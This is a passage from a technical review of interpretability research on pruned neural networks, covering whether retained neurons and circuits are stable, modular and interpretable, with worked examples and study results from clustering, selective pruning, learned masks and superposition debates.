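| Task | Neurons kept | Heads kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | 9,735 | 34 | 95.8% |
| Choose "he" or "she" to match a name | 3,291 | 32 | 98.4% |
| Choose a later year | 3,366 | 9 | 99.2% |

These circuits contain thousands of neurons rather than hundreds. The model's size doesn't explain the difference, because Haider and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and kept about 19% of its neurons for the pronoun task, or roughly 88,000. But their standard is much stricter, because they also remove most of the attention heads, feed in misleading activations and try to match the model's probabilities for every token. Their count also depends on $\lambda$, and a neuron that does little may survive because the penalty was too weak to remove it. So the number of neurons counted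 as carrying a task depends heavily on what is done to the rest of the model and how closely the circuit has to match the original.

Haider and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 3.2 1B with five random seeds for the masks, but only for the name task. Accuracy, the number of neurons kept in each layer and the choice of attention heads were very similar across seeds, and they conclude that the method consistently recovers the same circuits.

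The evidence supports the claim that separate searches keep the same attention heads. It is incomplete for neurons, because the comparison covered only how many survived in each layer, not which ones. Two searches that each kept a random 2,000 of a layer's 8,192 neurons would have identical counts but share only about 490 neurons.

### Do the same neurons recur from one example to the next?

Li and Subramani compared the individual neurons directly. They used six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every neuron and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. A neuron belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then measured what share of each example's circuit was also in the task's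 circuit, and repeated the analysis with whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons.

They also tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured how much accuracy on the task fell, then subtracted the average fall when they zeroed the other five tasks' circuits instead. The table gives results for RelP and for EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients that moves the whole input in steps instead of one activation. The coverage figures are medians over models and tasks, and the specificity figures are means.

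| | Heads and blocks (EAP-IG / RelP) | Neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an example's circuit that recurs | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra damage from a task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Much the same heads and blocks recur across examples whatever the task, but the neurons that recur are mostly specific to one task. The neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlap, except for those of the two sets of science questions, and removing a task's own neurons harms performance on it far more than removing another task's. A task's neurons make up only a small part of any one example's circuit, which has about 24,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, compared with an average of 2,242 in a task's circuit under EAP-IG.

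Removing the few neurons that recur lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. The specificity result also held when Li and Subramani set removed neurons to their average activations instead of zero. The name task was an exception because removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

A coverage of 4% is small but far above chance. If every example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost certainly none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. The cut-off at one half also hides partial overlap. If each neuron in some pool appeared in 40% of the examples, any two examples would share about 40% of their neurons, but coverage would be zero.

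### How a stable mask and varying circuits can both be right

The two studies agree about attention heads. Haider and colleagues found stable heads across seeds, and Li and Subramani found that heads and blocks recur across examples. Their apparent conflict is about neurons, and considering what each method has to find largely resolves it.

In a hypothetical task with 100 possible names, each name has nine neurons of its own and all the names share one more, so every prompt uses ten. A mask that works for the whole dataset must keep all 901 neurons, and the search for it could find the same 901 from any starting point. But only the shared neuron appears in at least half of the prompts, so the recurring part is 10% of each prompt's circuit. The mask is stable because it contains the neurons for every name, which also helps explain its size.

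The real name task seems to work somewhat this way. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the form of the sentence, while the features that identify the name vary between prompts.

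Averaging also makes a circuit for a whole dataset more stable than one for a single example. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from input to input even when researchers measure each component's effect exactly. A fixed cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits, because a neuron can score just above the cut-off on one example and just below it on the next. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable as researchers used more images to find them.

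But large samples don't guarantee stability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that EAP-IG finds significantly different connections on a new sample of the same kind of data. It also found that sentences with different templates activate different circuits, so a circuit that is stable on one template may not describe the task in general.

The 200 neurons for verb agreement are consistent with this too. Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over 300 pairs, and the selected neurons also worked on sentences not used to select them. The same few neurons can work for every sentence because the answer depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas addition and science questions need different information each time. Li and Subramani's circuits are also much larger, and many of the lower-ranked neurons in them may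 contribute little. When Li and Subramani took only the top 1% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, about 2,400 per example, roughly 350 recurred in at least half of the addition problems. That is the same order of magnitude as Arora and colleagues' circuit, although the models and tasks differ.

The scoring method can affect which neurons are selected as much as the example does. For the same model and task, the circuits selected by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.16 (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either). Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 28% of their neurons.

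Circuits with different structures may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeats, but connections found with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When two parts can do the same job, a search that removes one part at a time may keep either, and small differences in the data can determine which. Makou and colleagues studied connections between whole heads and blocks, so it is unclear how much of the variation among neurons has the same cause.

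## Do the retained neurons form separate functional modules?

Baan and colleagues' functional groups show which neurons a classifier can use to read off a piece of information, but not that those neurons work as a separate part of the network, or module. A structural module, or cluster, is a set of neurons strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. A functional module is a set of neurons whose removal harms one ability and spares the others.

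A network can have either kind without the other. Suppose a small network takes two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and computes the distance between them with two ReLU neurons, one for each term:

$$|p-q| = \mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$$

Without the neuron for $p-q$, the network answers 0 instead of 2 when $p$ is 5 and $q$ is 3, but it is still right whenever $q$ is larger than $p$. Each neuron is therefore a functional module. The two neurons don't form separate clusters, because both connect to the same inputs and the same output, and all six weights have size 1.

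A larger network could contain two copies of this network, each with its own copy of the inputs, and output the average of their answers. The copies connect only at the output, so they form two clear clusters. But removing either copy halves every answer, whichever number is larger, so neither has a distinct function.

### Finding clusters in the weights

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, looked for clusters using only a network's weights. They treat the network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. An algorithm called spectral clustering divides the neurons into a chosen number of clusters, $X_1$ to $X_k$. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how cleanly the clusters separate:

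$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections between cluster $i$ and the rest of the network. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of each of the cluster's neurons' incoming and outgoing connection strengths.

Suppose one cluster in the doubled network contains the first copy and the output neuron, and the other contains the second copy. The connections between the clusters have a total weight of 1 (two weights of 0.5), and the clusters' volumes are 11 and 9. The n-cut is 1/11 + 1/9, or about 0.20. Dividing this by the number of clusters gives 10%, the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. For the single network, this share is at least 51% for every division into two clusters.

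A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones will look somewhat clustered even if the arrangement of the weights means nothing. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer many times and measured the n-cut of each shuffled copy. Each copy has the same weights as the original, including the same number of zeros, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than all its copies, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

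### How clustered are trained networks?

The 2020 experiments used small image classifiers with 90% of their weights pruned. With four clusters, seven of the ten networks trained on handwritten digits each had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Of the ten trained on small photographs, one had a lower n-cut than all its copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs.

Training with dropout made the networks more clustered. All ten digit networks and nine of the ten photograph networks trained this way were more clustered than all of their copies. The increase was unexpected because dropout discourages neurons from relying on just a few others. The paper leaves the reason as an open question.

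*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 12 clusters and more kinds of network. The table shows the average share of connection weight that leads out of a cluster in the digit classifiers, calculated from the paper's n-cuts.

| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 85–87% | – |
| Ordinary | 84% | 85% |
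| With dropout | 83% | 86% |
| Ordinary, then weight pruning | 74% | 77% |
| With dropout, then weight pruning | 70% | 77% |

In every trained condition shown, all five networks were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies, so the clustering is real. It is slight, though, because even in the most clustered networks about 70% of the connection weight leads out of the clusters. The 2020 paper calls its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Most of the drop from 84% to 74% comes from having fewer connections, since the shuffled copies fall nearly as far.

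Training seems to produce clusters only when the network learns something from it. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks given 60,000 of these images learned nothing and were no more clustered than their copies. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clustered than every one of their copies.

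Clusters may also reflect parts of a task that a network can work on separately. In one test, the network saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. All five pruned networks were more clustered than all their copies. When both images showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, three of the five were. But networks trained on a mix of two unrelated sets of images were no more clustered than networks trained on the simpler set alone. The researchers had expected them to be more clustered if different regions specialise in different inputs.

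Other kinds of network gave weaker results. After pruning, none of 40 small convolutional networks was more clustered than all its copies. Six large, well-known image classifiers were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 copies, though sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185. Pruned digit classifiers trained with a penalty on the absolute size of their weights were far less clustered than their copies.

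The n-cut has the same weakness as connection strength, in that rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change either measure without changing what the network computes. Filan and colleagues standardised each neuron's weights when they trained networks to form clusters, but their basic measure uses the weights as they are.

A low n-cut also doesn't mean the strongest neurons make up the modules. A strongly connected neuron can belong to one cluster or link several clusters, and neurons that link clusters raise the n-cut.

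### Do the clusters have functions?

In an early test, the 2020 paper divided a pruned clothing classifier into ten clusters and switched off the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer. It counted a part as important if it held at least 5% of the layer's neurons, and if switching it off lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and did more damage than switching off 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Some parts met all three conditions, but many did not.

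A cluster can be important without having a specific function, since every answer might depend on it. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether removing a cluster hurts some classes of image more than others. They switched off each cluster's neurons one layer at a time, measured how much accuracy each class lost, and took the difference between the largest and smallest losses. A cluster devoted to recognising shoes, for example, should produce a large difference. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

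The clusters almost never produced larger gaps than the random groups, and often produced smaller ones. In VGG-16, the typical gap for the clusters was roughly a third smaller. By this test, the clusters are not functional modules for recognising particular classes.

Unusually many clusters were highly important to overall accuracy, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group of neurons. In a medium-sized photograph classifier, removing a typical cluster found from the weights did only about half as much damage as removing a random group.

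Clusters did better on a test of what their neurons respond to. Hod and colleagues generated images to excite all the neurons in a group at once. One image could usually excite a cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related patterns. The advantage was only about 9% to 16% for clusters found from the weights of VGG-16. It was around 100% for some clusters found from activations, but this is less surprising because the method had grouped neurons whose activations were correlated.

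Clusters may handle visual patterns that many classes share, such as textures or edges. This would explain both results, because removing a cluster would then harm performance slightly on many classes.

### Removing one ability from a language model

Another approach starts from an ability and looks for the neurons behind it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to predict computer code while keeping the ability to predict other text. They call their method selective pruning and score each neuron by a ratio:

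$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average } |a| \text{ on the text to forget}}{\text{average } |a| \text{ on the text to retain} + \epsilon}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3. One that averages 2.0 on code and 2.5 on other text scores 0.8, so the first would be removed before the second, although its activation on code is weaker. The ratio also avoids the rescaling problem, because multiplying a neuron's activation by ten multiplies both averages by ten.

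A model's MLP neurons were removed 2% at a time, highest scores first, and the scores were recalculated after each step. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, accuracy at predicting the next token had at one stage fallen by about 35% on code and about 5% on general text. At a later stage, the losses were about 80% and 20%. If coding had its own module, code accuracy could have collapsed with almost no loss elsewhere.

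The separation varied with the task and the model. In image models, recognising birds separated well from recognising other things. Python separated less well from other programming languages than code did from general text. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons in four smaller language models, the gap between the two losses of accuracy peaked at 46 to 60 points, compared with 28 to 47 points when they pruned neurons in the attention blocks.

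Abilities were harder to separate in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in the other three model families, which were trained with it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would spread abilities out. Their result fits Filan and colleagues' finding that networks trained with dropout are more clustered, but the model families differ in other ways too, so dropout may not be the cause.

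The test measures next-token prediction, so a lower score could reflect a loss of programming skill or only a failure to predict brackets and indentation. A lower score also doesn't prove that the ability is permanently lost. In Michaud and colleagues' parity networks, a little retraining often restored a skill that pruning had removed.

### Do related subjects share neurons?

In a follow-up, *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) used the same kind of ratio to select neurons for many subjects and compared the sets. (The printed formula inverts this ratio, probably by mistake, since removing the selected neurons did harm performance on the target subject.) They studied the language model Mistral 7B and the image classifier ViT. For each subject, they removed enough neurons to cause a chosen drop in accuracy, which took on average 3.4% of Mistral's MLP neurons and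 12.5% of ViT's.

Removing the neurons selected for one subject often reduced performance on related subjects too. Removing those selected for medical research papers lowered Mistral's scores on questions about professional medicine, anatomy and genetics. In ViT, removing the neurons selected for fish also affected performance on aquatic mammals and reptiles.

There were exceptions. Removing the neurons selected for legal texts had only a modest effect on questions about professional law. Removing those selected for philosophy papers harmed the prediction of European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons selected for the proceedings did. In ViT, removal was also much less selective when the researchers aimed for an 80% drop in accuracy than when they aimed for a 50% drop.

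They then repeated the selection on untrained copies of both models, with random weights. The pattern of overlaps between subjects looked quite similar to the trained models', even though an untrained model's neurons can't have learned to specialise. The test used only one random copy of each model, but the resemblance was clear in both.

Pochinkov and colleagues take this as some evidence for a weak form of the lottery-ticket hypothesis, in which useful structure is partly present before training. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs activate many of the same neurons. Each neuron in the first layer of an untrained network computes a fixed, randomly weighted sum of its inputs, so two pictures with the same blue background will tend to activate the same neurons. The neurons retained for two subjects can therefore overlap because the subjects' data are similar.

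Training changed how much the sets of retained neurons overlapped. In ViT, two groups of vehicles shared few neurons in the untrained copy but many more in the trained one. Overlaps between dissimilar subjects tended to shrink, and Mistral's overlaps shrank overall. The difference between the trained and untrained models is better evidence of learned specialisation than the trained model's overlaps alone.

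The researchers also compared these sets with clusters. Unlike Filan and colleagues, they clustered neurons in the same layer by how similar their incoming weights were. A subject's neurons were more concentrated in a few clusters in the trained models than in the untrained ones. The effect was strongest in ViT's early layers and in Mistral's early and late layers. Some concentration is to be expected, because neurons with similar incoming weights also have similar activations.

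### Does a language model contain personality subnetworks?

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a language model already contains separate subnetworks for different personalities, and that pruning can isolate them without any training.

Their method removes individual weights rather than whole neurons. It runs the model on a small set of examples of a personality and gives each weight a weight-times-activation score like the one described earlier. For each neuron in a layer, a mask keeps the highest-scoring share of incoming weights, often 40%, and sets the rest to zero. Changing the mask changes the model's personality. A second version, for opposite traits, favours weights whose inputs differ most between the two sets of examples.

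The researchers tested the masks on the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire, which classifies people on four two-way scales such as introvert or extravert. The best setting produced the intended type 75% of the time, which would be 12 of the 16. When the models role-played characters from television series and other fiction, the masks worked better than describing the character in the prompt. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy on characters from *Friends* rose from 18.4% to 41.8%.

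Results for traits such as seeking power were mixed. Llama 2 13B scored 41.0% with a prompt, 56.5% with the best mask and 64.0% after fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues describe this test as binary classification, so guessing would score 50% if both answers are equally common. On a test of identifying hallucinations, the model scored 96.0% with the best mask and 58.5% with a prompt.

The masks are hard to describe as separate subnetworks. In Llama 2 13B, the masks for introverts and extraverts differ in only 1.34% of their entries on average, and the opposing masks on the other three personality scales differ in about 0.8% to 1.1%. Two masks with different effects therefore leave almost the same pruned network. If they remove equal numbers of weights, their difference in behaviour must come from those few entries. This is evidence that a few weights can shift a model's style, but a functional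 module would need weights that matter for one personality and not for the others.

Prompting, retrieval of examples and fine-tuning all leave the network unpruned, so comparing the masks with them can't show how much of the effect comes from pruning in general. Removing most of a model's weights may change its answers to a personality questionnaire no matter which examples were used to choose the weights. A mask made from neutral text, or a random mask that keeps the same number of weights, would give a baseline.

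Ye and colleagues also tested whether particular layers cause the change. Llama 3 8B normally answers as an extraverted, "judging" type, and a mask made it answer as an introverted, "perceiving" one. They then restored the missing weights one matrix at a time. This had little effect for most of the attention matrices, but restoring one matrix in an early MLP block moved the score from 15–4 in favour of perceiving to 13–6 in favour of judging.

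They conclude that the subnetwork contains a real causal pathway for the personality. The test does show that pruning this matrix was partly responsible for the new behaviour. But because it restores the weights that the mask removed, it shows what those weights contribute to the model's usual personality, not that the weights the mask kept produce the new one. Repairing a damaged layer in any pruned network might have a similar effect, and running the same test with a random mask would help to check this.

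### Learned masks for addition and multiplication

A mask can also be trained. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) train a network on a whole task, freeze its weights, and then train a mask on part of the task. Each weight has an adjustable probability of being kept, and a penalty pushes that probability down unless the weight helps. The final mask keeps only the weights whose probability is above one half.

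In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. An extra input indicated the operation. The researchers trained one mask for each operation and also tested inverted masks, which remove exactly the weights the original masks kept. They used a feedforward network, in which signals pass through once, and an LSTM, a recurrent design related to the GRU. The table shows the accuracy of each.

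| Weights left in place | Feedforward, adding | Feedforward, multiplying | LSTM, adding | LSTM, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those kept for addition | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Those kept for multiplication | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| All except those kept for addition | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| All except those kept for multiplication | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

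The last two rows show that the operations are entangled, although the second and third rows look like evidence of perfect modules. With the addition mask, the feedforward network even tended to add when the input called for multiplication, but removing the weights for addition from the LSTM also destroyed multiplication. Weights can thus be enough for one ability without being a functional module, because other abilities may depend on them too.

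In a second experiment, networks received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, through separate inputs and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$. The networks shared few weights between the two additions, although an efficient solution would use the same weights for both. Removing the LSTM's weights for the first sum cut its accuracy on that sum to 2% but left its accuracy on the second at 100%, which shows that the LSTM had learned to add each pair separately.

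Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what the network has to compute. A functional module found by removing weights may therefore reflect which inputs and outputs it connects, and two separate modules may perform the same computation.

### Are combinations built from reusable parts?

The original lookup-table experiment tested whether a network combines things it has learned separately. Csordás and colleagues tested this too with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into moves ("JUMP JUMP"). They trained networks on all kinds of commands, so the weights could handle every combination. Then they trained masks on data in which "jump" appeared only on its own and words like "twice" appeared only with other actions.

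Accuracy on the missing combinations, such as "jump twice", fell sharply because the mask had removed weights that the network needed only for those combinations. In the LSTM's output layer, it had removed almost half of the weights for producing "JUMP". If the network had used one rule for "twice" and a separate part for "jump", the mask would have kept both, and "jump twice" would still have worked. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than general rules.

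In image classifiers, their masks revealed weights specific to single classes, which Hod and colleagues' clustering had not. When they trained a mask on every class but one, a small network's accuracy fell by 40% to 60% on the missing class and changed little on the others. Removing the weights specific to aeroplanes made the network misclassify aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. The network relied more on class-specific weights when trained with dropout.

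In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about combinations. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images, each showing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A network could solve this by checking separately for "inside" and "touching", or by learning a single template for the combination.

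The researchers trained a mask for "inside" and tested it on two kinds of question. In the first, the odd image had touching shapes with neither inside the other, so the network had to check for "inside". In the second, one shape was inside the other but not touching it, so the network had to check for "touching". If the network has a module for "inside", the part the mask keeps should succeed on the first kind and fail on the second, and the rest of the network should do the reverse. If the network learned only a template, each part should score about equally on both kinds.

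The researchers ran similar tests with sentences, using singular and plural subjects and verbs in place of the shapes. Many of the networks had separate subnetworks for the two checks, though most didn't divide the task perfectly. Language models that had learned from general text before training on the task showed this structure more consistently.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Lepori and colleagues looked for separate parts behind one fixed combination, whereas the SCAN experiment tested whether a network uses the same parts in many combinations. A network could have separate parts for "inside" and "touching" and still learn new parts for the next task that involves those relations.

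### Does a mask find a module or create one?

Training a mask can create an ability that the network never had. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained only a mask on a network with random weights and got performance well above chance. That network had no module to find, so the training created one by selecting from the possible masks. A network with just 1,000 weights has $2^{1000}$ possible masks, or about $10^{301}$.

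Csordás and colleagues checked their masks by applying them to only half of each network's layers. If masking had created a new computation, the masked layers would probably produce signals that the unmasked layers couldn't use. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, which suggests that the masks had mostly preserved the original computation. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task. The researchers suggest that this network may have combined several alternative pathways, and that masking only half the layers interrupted some of them.

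They also tested whether the method could detect shared weights by editing a double-addition network so that its hidden layers received both pairs of numbers in the same form. The masks for the two sums then shared nearly all their hidden weights, so the lack of sharing in the unedited networks was not due to the method missing it.

Repeating the search gives similar masks. In image classifiers, two masks trained for the same pair of classes had an average overlap of 93% (the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either). This rules out an arbitrary choice of weights, but a training method that creates modules could also create the same one each time.

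Whether the retained weights appear to form a separate module also depends on what else the researcher removes. In the double-addition task, Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that the mask had kept for one sum, but only from the hidden layers. The network still got that sum right about 90% of the time. When they also limited the input and output layers to the weights kept by a mask for the full task, accuracy on that sum fell to 7% in the feedforward network. The hidden layers apparently held several ways to add the numbers, and the mask had found one of them.

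The examples used to train a mask also affect how strong the evidence for a module is. Csordás and colleagues trained their masks on parts of the original task, so the network had already learned every correct answer. Lepori and colleagues had to change some of the answers. Their original networks learned to reject an image with one shape inside the other but not touching it, while the mask for "inside" was trained to accept it. Training therefore pushed the mask to ignore touching, so its failure on questions about touching is weak evidence that a module existed before the mask was trained.

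Removing the "inside" subnetwork is more informative. The researchers trained the mask to select a few weights that perform the "inside" check well, but they never trained the remaining weights to detect whether the shapes touch. If those weights can still do so, the ability probably comes from the original network.

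## Are the important neurons the ones people can interpret?

Early experiments on image classifiers found almost no relationship between how important a neuron is to the network and how easy it is to understand. Keeping only the most important neurons therefore may not leave a network that people can understand. In late 2026, several groups reported that most neurons in language models are easier to understand than researchers had believed, but this doesn't establish that the neurons that are easiest to understand are the ones a model depends on.

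### The history, 2018 to 2024

In the 2018 paper *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, researchers at DeepMind measured how strongly each unit of an image classifier favours one class of image. (A unit here is a neuron or a convolutional filter.) Their score is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

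Researchers set units to zero and recorded how much the loss on new images rose. They compared this rise with each unit's selectivity, meaning how strongly it responds to one class over the others. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less harm. Selective filters were also no more important than other filters in a large ResNet. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, summarised the result by saying that "cat neurons" matter no more than neurons whose activity is confusing.

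Class selectivity is a narrow measure of interpretability, though. A filter that responds to fur would score low because many animals have fur, yet what it detects is easy to describe. The researchers got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes, but they didn't test selectivity for features such as fur. Averaging the loss over all images also makes specialised units look less important. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is active only for cats can directly help with about one image in ten, so removing it may barely change the average even if the network can't recognise cats without it.

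In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau pruned a network's weights and counted how many interpretable units remained. They used network dissection, which checks whether the parts of an image that activate a unit match the parts that people have labelled with a concept. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs kept the same number of interpretable units until more than 90% of its parameters were gone and its accuracy began to fall. Because they pruned weights rather than neurons, the result doesn't show whether keeping the neurons ranked most important would also keep the interpretable ones.

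Five years later, von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, studied the same question in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They removed individual weights, whole filters or the input channels of filters, and retrained most of the networks for 50 passes through the data. They measured interpretability with an automatic score of how easily one can predict which images will activate a unit, given examples that activate it strongly and weakly. The correlation between this score and the share of the network removed was 0.092, which they treated as no relationship.

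Their more useful finding is that pruned networks still scored highly without retraining, even with accuracy as low as 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. As von Rad and Seuffert point out, a network that mostly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units and almost no ability to classify. The final layer's units, which stand for the classes and should be the easiest to interpret, scored consistently low. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether pruning affects interpretability, but it shows that a unit can be predictable in a network that no longer works.

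### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples from a ResNet-50, including one neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to hedge mazes and toy terriers. A 2023 summary by Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

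The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the results are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, which is correct. If B and C are present together, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and B and C each get only 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well if the concepts rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons can represent far more concepts than it has neurons this way, with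 only slight interference between most of them.

If networks work like this, single neurons are a poor unit for both pruning and interpretation. In the example, deleting neuron 1 removes all trace of A and weakens B and C to 0.75. Deleting neuron 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C impossible to tell apart. Neither neuron alone can keep all three concepts, and neither corresponds to a single concept.

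But polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. If concept A sets two neurons to 0.71 and 0.71, and concept B sets them to 0.71 and −0.71, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes this distinction and adds that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. According to the survey, no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much comes from concepts being spread across neurons in this way.

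Early attempts to describe neurons in language models went badly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts one in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Results like this led many researchers to study features learned by sparse autoencoders instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also cites the DeepMind deletion study in connection with this move away from single neurons.

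### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence, including some he had helped find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah described a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. This became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, and that the network therefore wasn't storing it there.

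He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been interpretable in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the response to a shortage of neurons, these versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures instead.

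Cammarata trained those small networks from scratch, so pruned networks may behave differently. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that aggressive pruning of image classifiers merged dissimilar visual patterns, even though accuracy held up. This could be the same broadening described less favourably, or a pruned network could have to mix concepts that a small network trained from scratch would have kept apart.

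Cammarata estimates from early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (each pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) do one main job, often with minor variations. About 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. Counting the two signs separately makes sense for gated neurons because their positive and negative activations have opposite effects. It also makes the neurons look more interpretable, because a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two clean poles rather than one polysemantic neuron.

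He thinks many of the apparent extra jobs come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's original job expands to related cases during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected an arbitrary mixture.

The figure rose from 1.7% to 90% partly because the standard changed, as well as because the tools were better and the models newer. The 2023 explanations had to account for most of the variation in a neuron's activity. Cammarata asks whether a neuron's activations, mainly the strong ones, have one main role. A neuron can meet that standard even if no short description predicts its activity well.

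### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata's co-authors on the companion paper, tested whether descriptions of neurons lead to correct predictions. They first traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron in a particular context and which later ones use its output, then grouped contexts with similar traces into "modes". Two texts with little in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

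AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token where it was highly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
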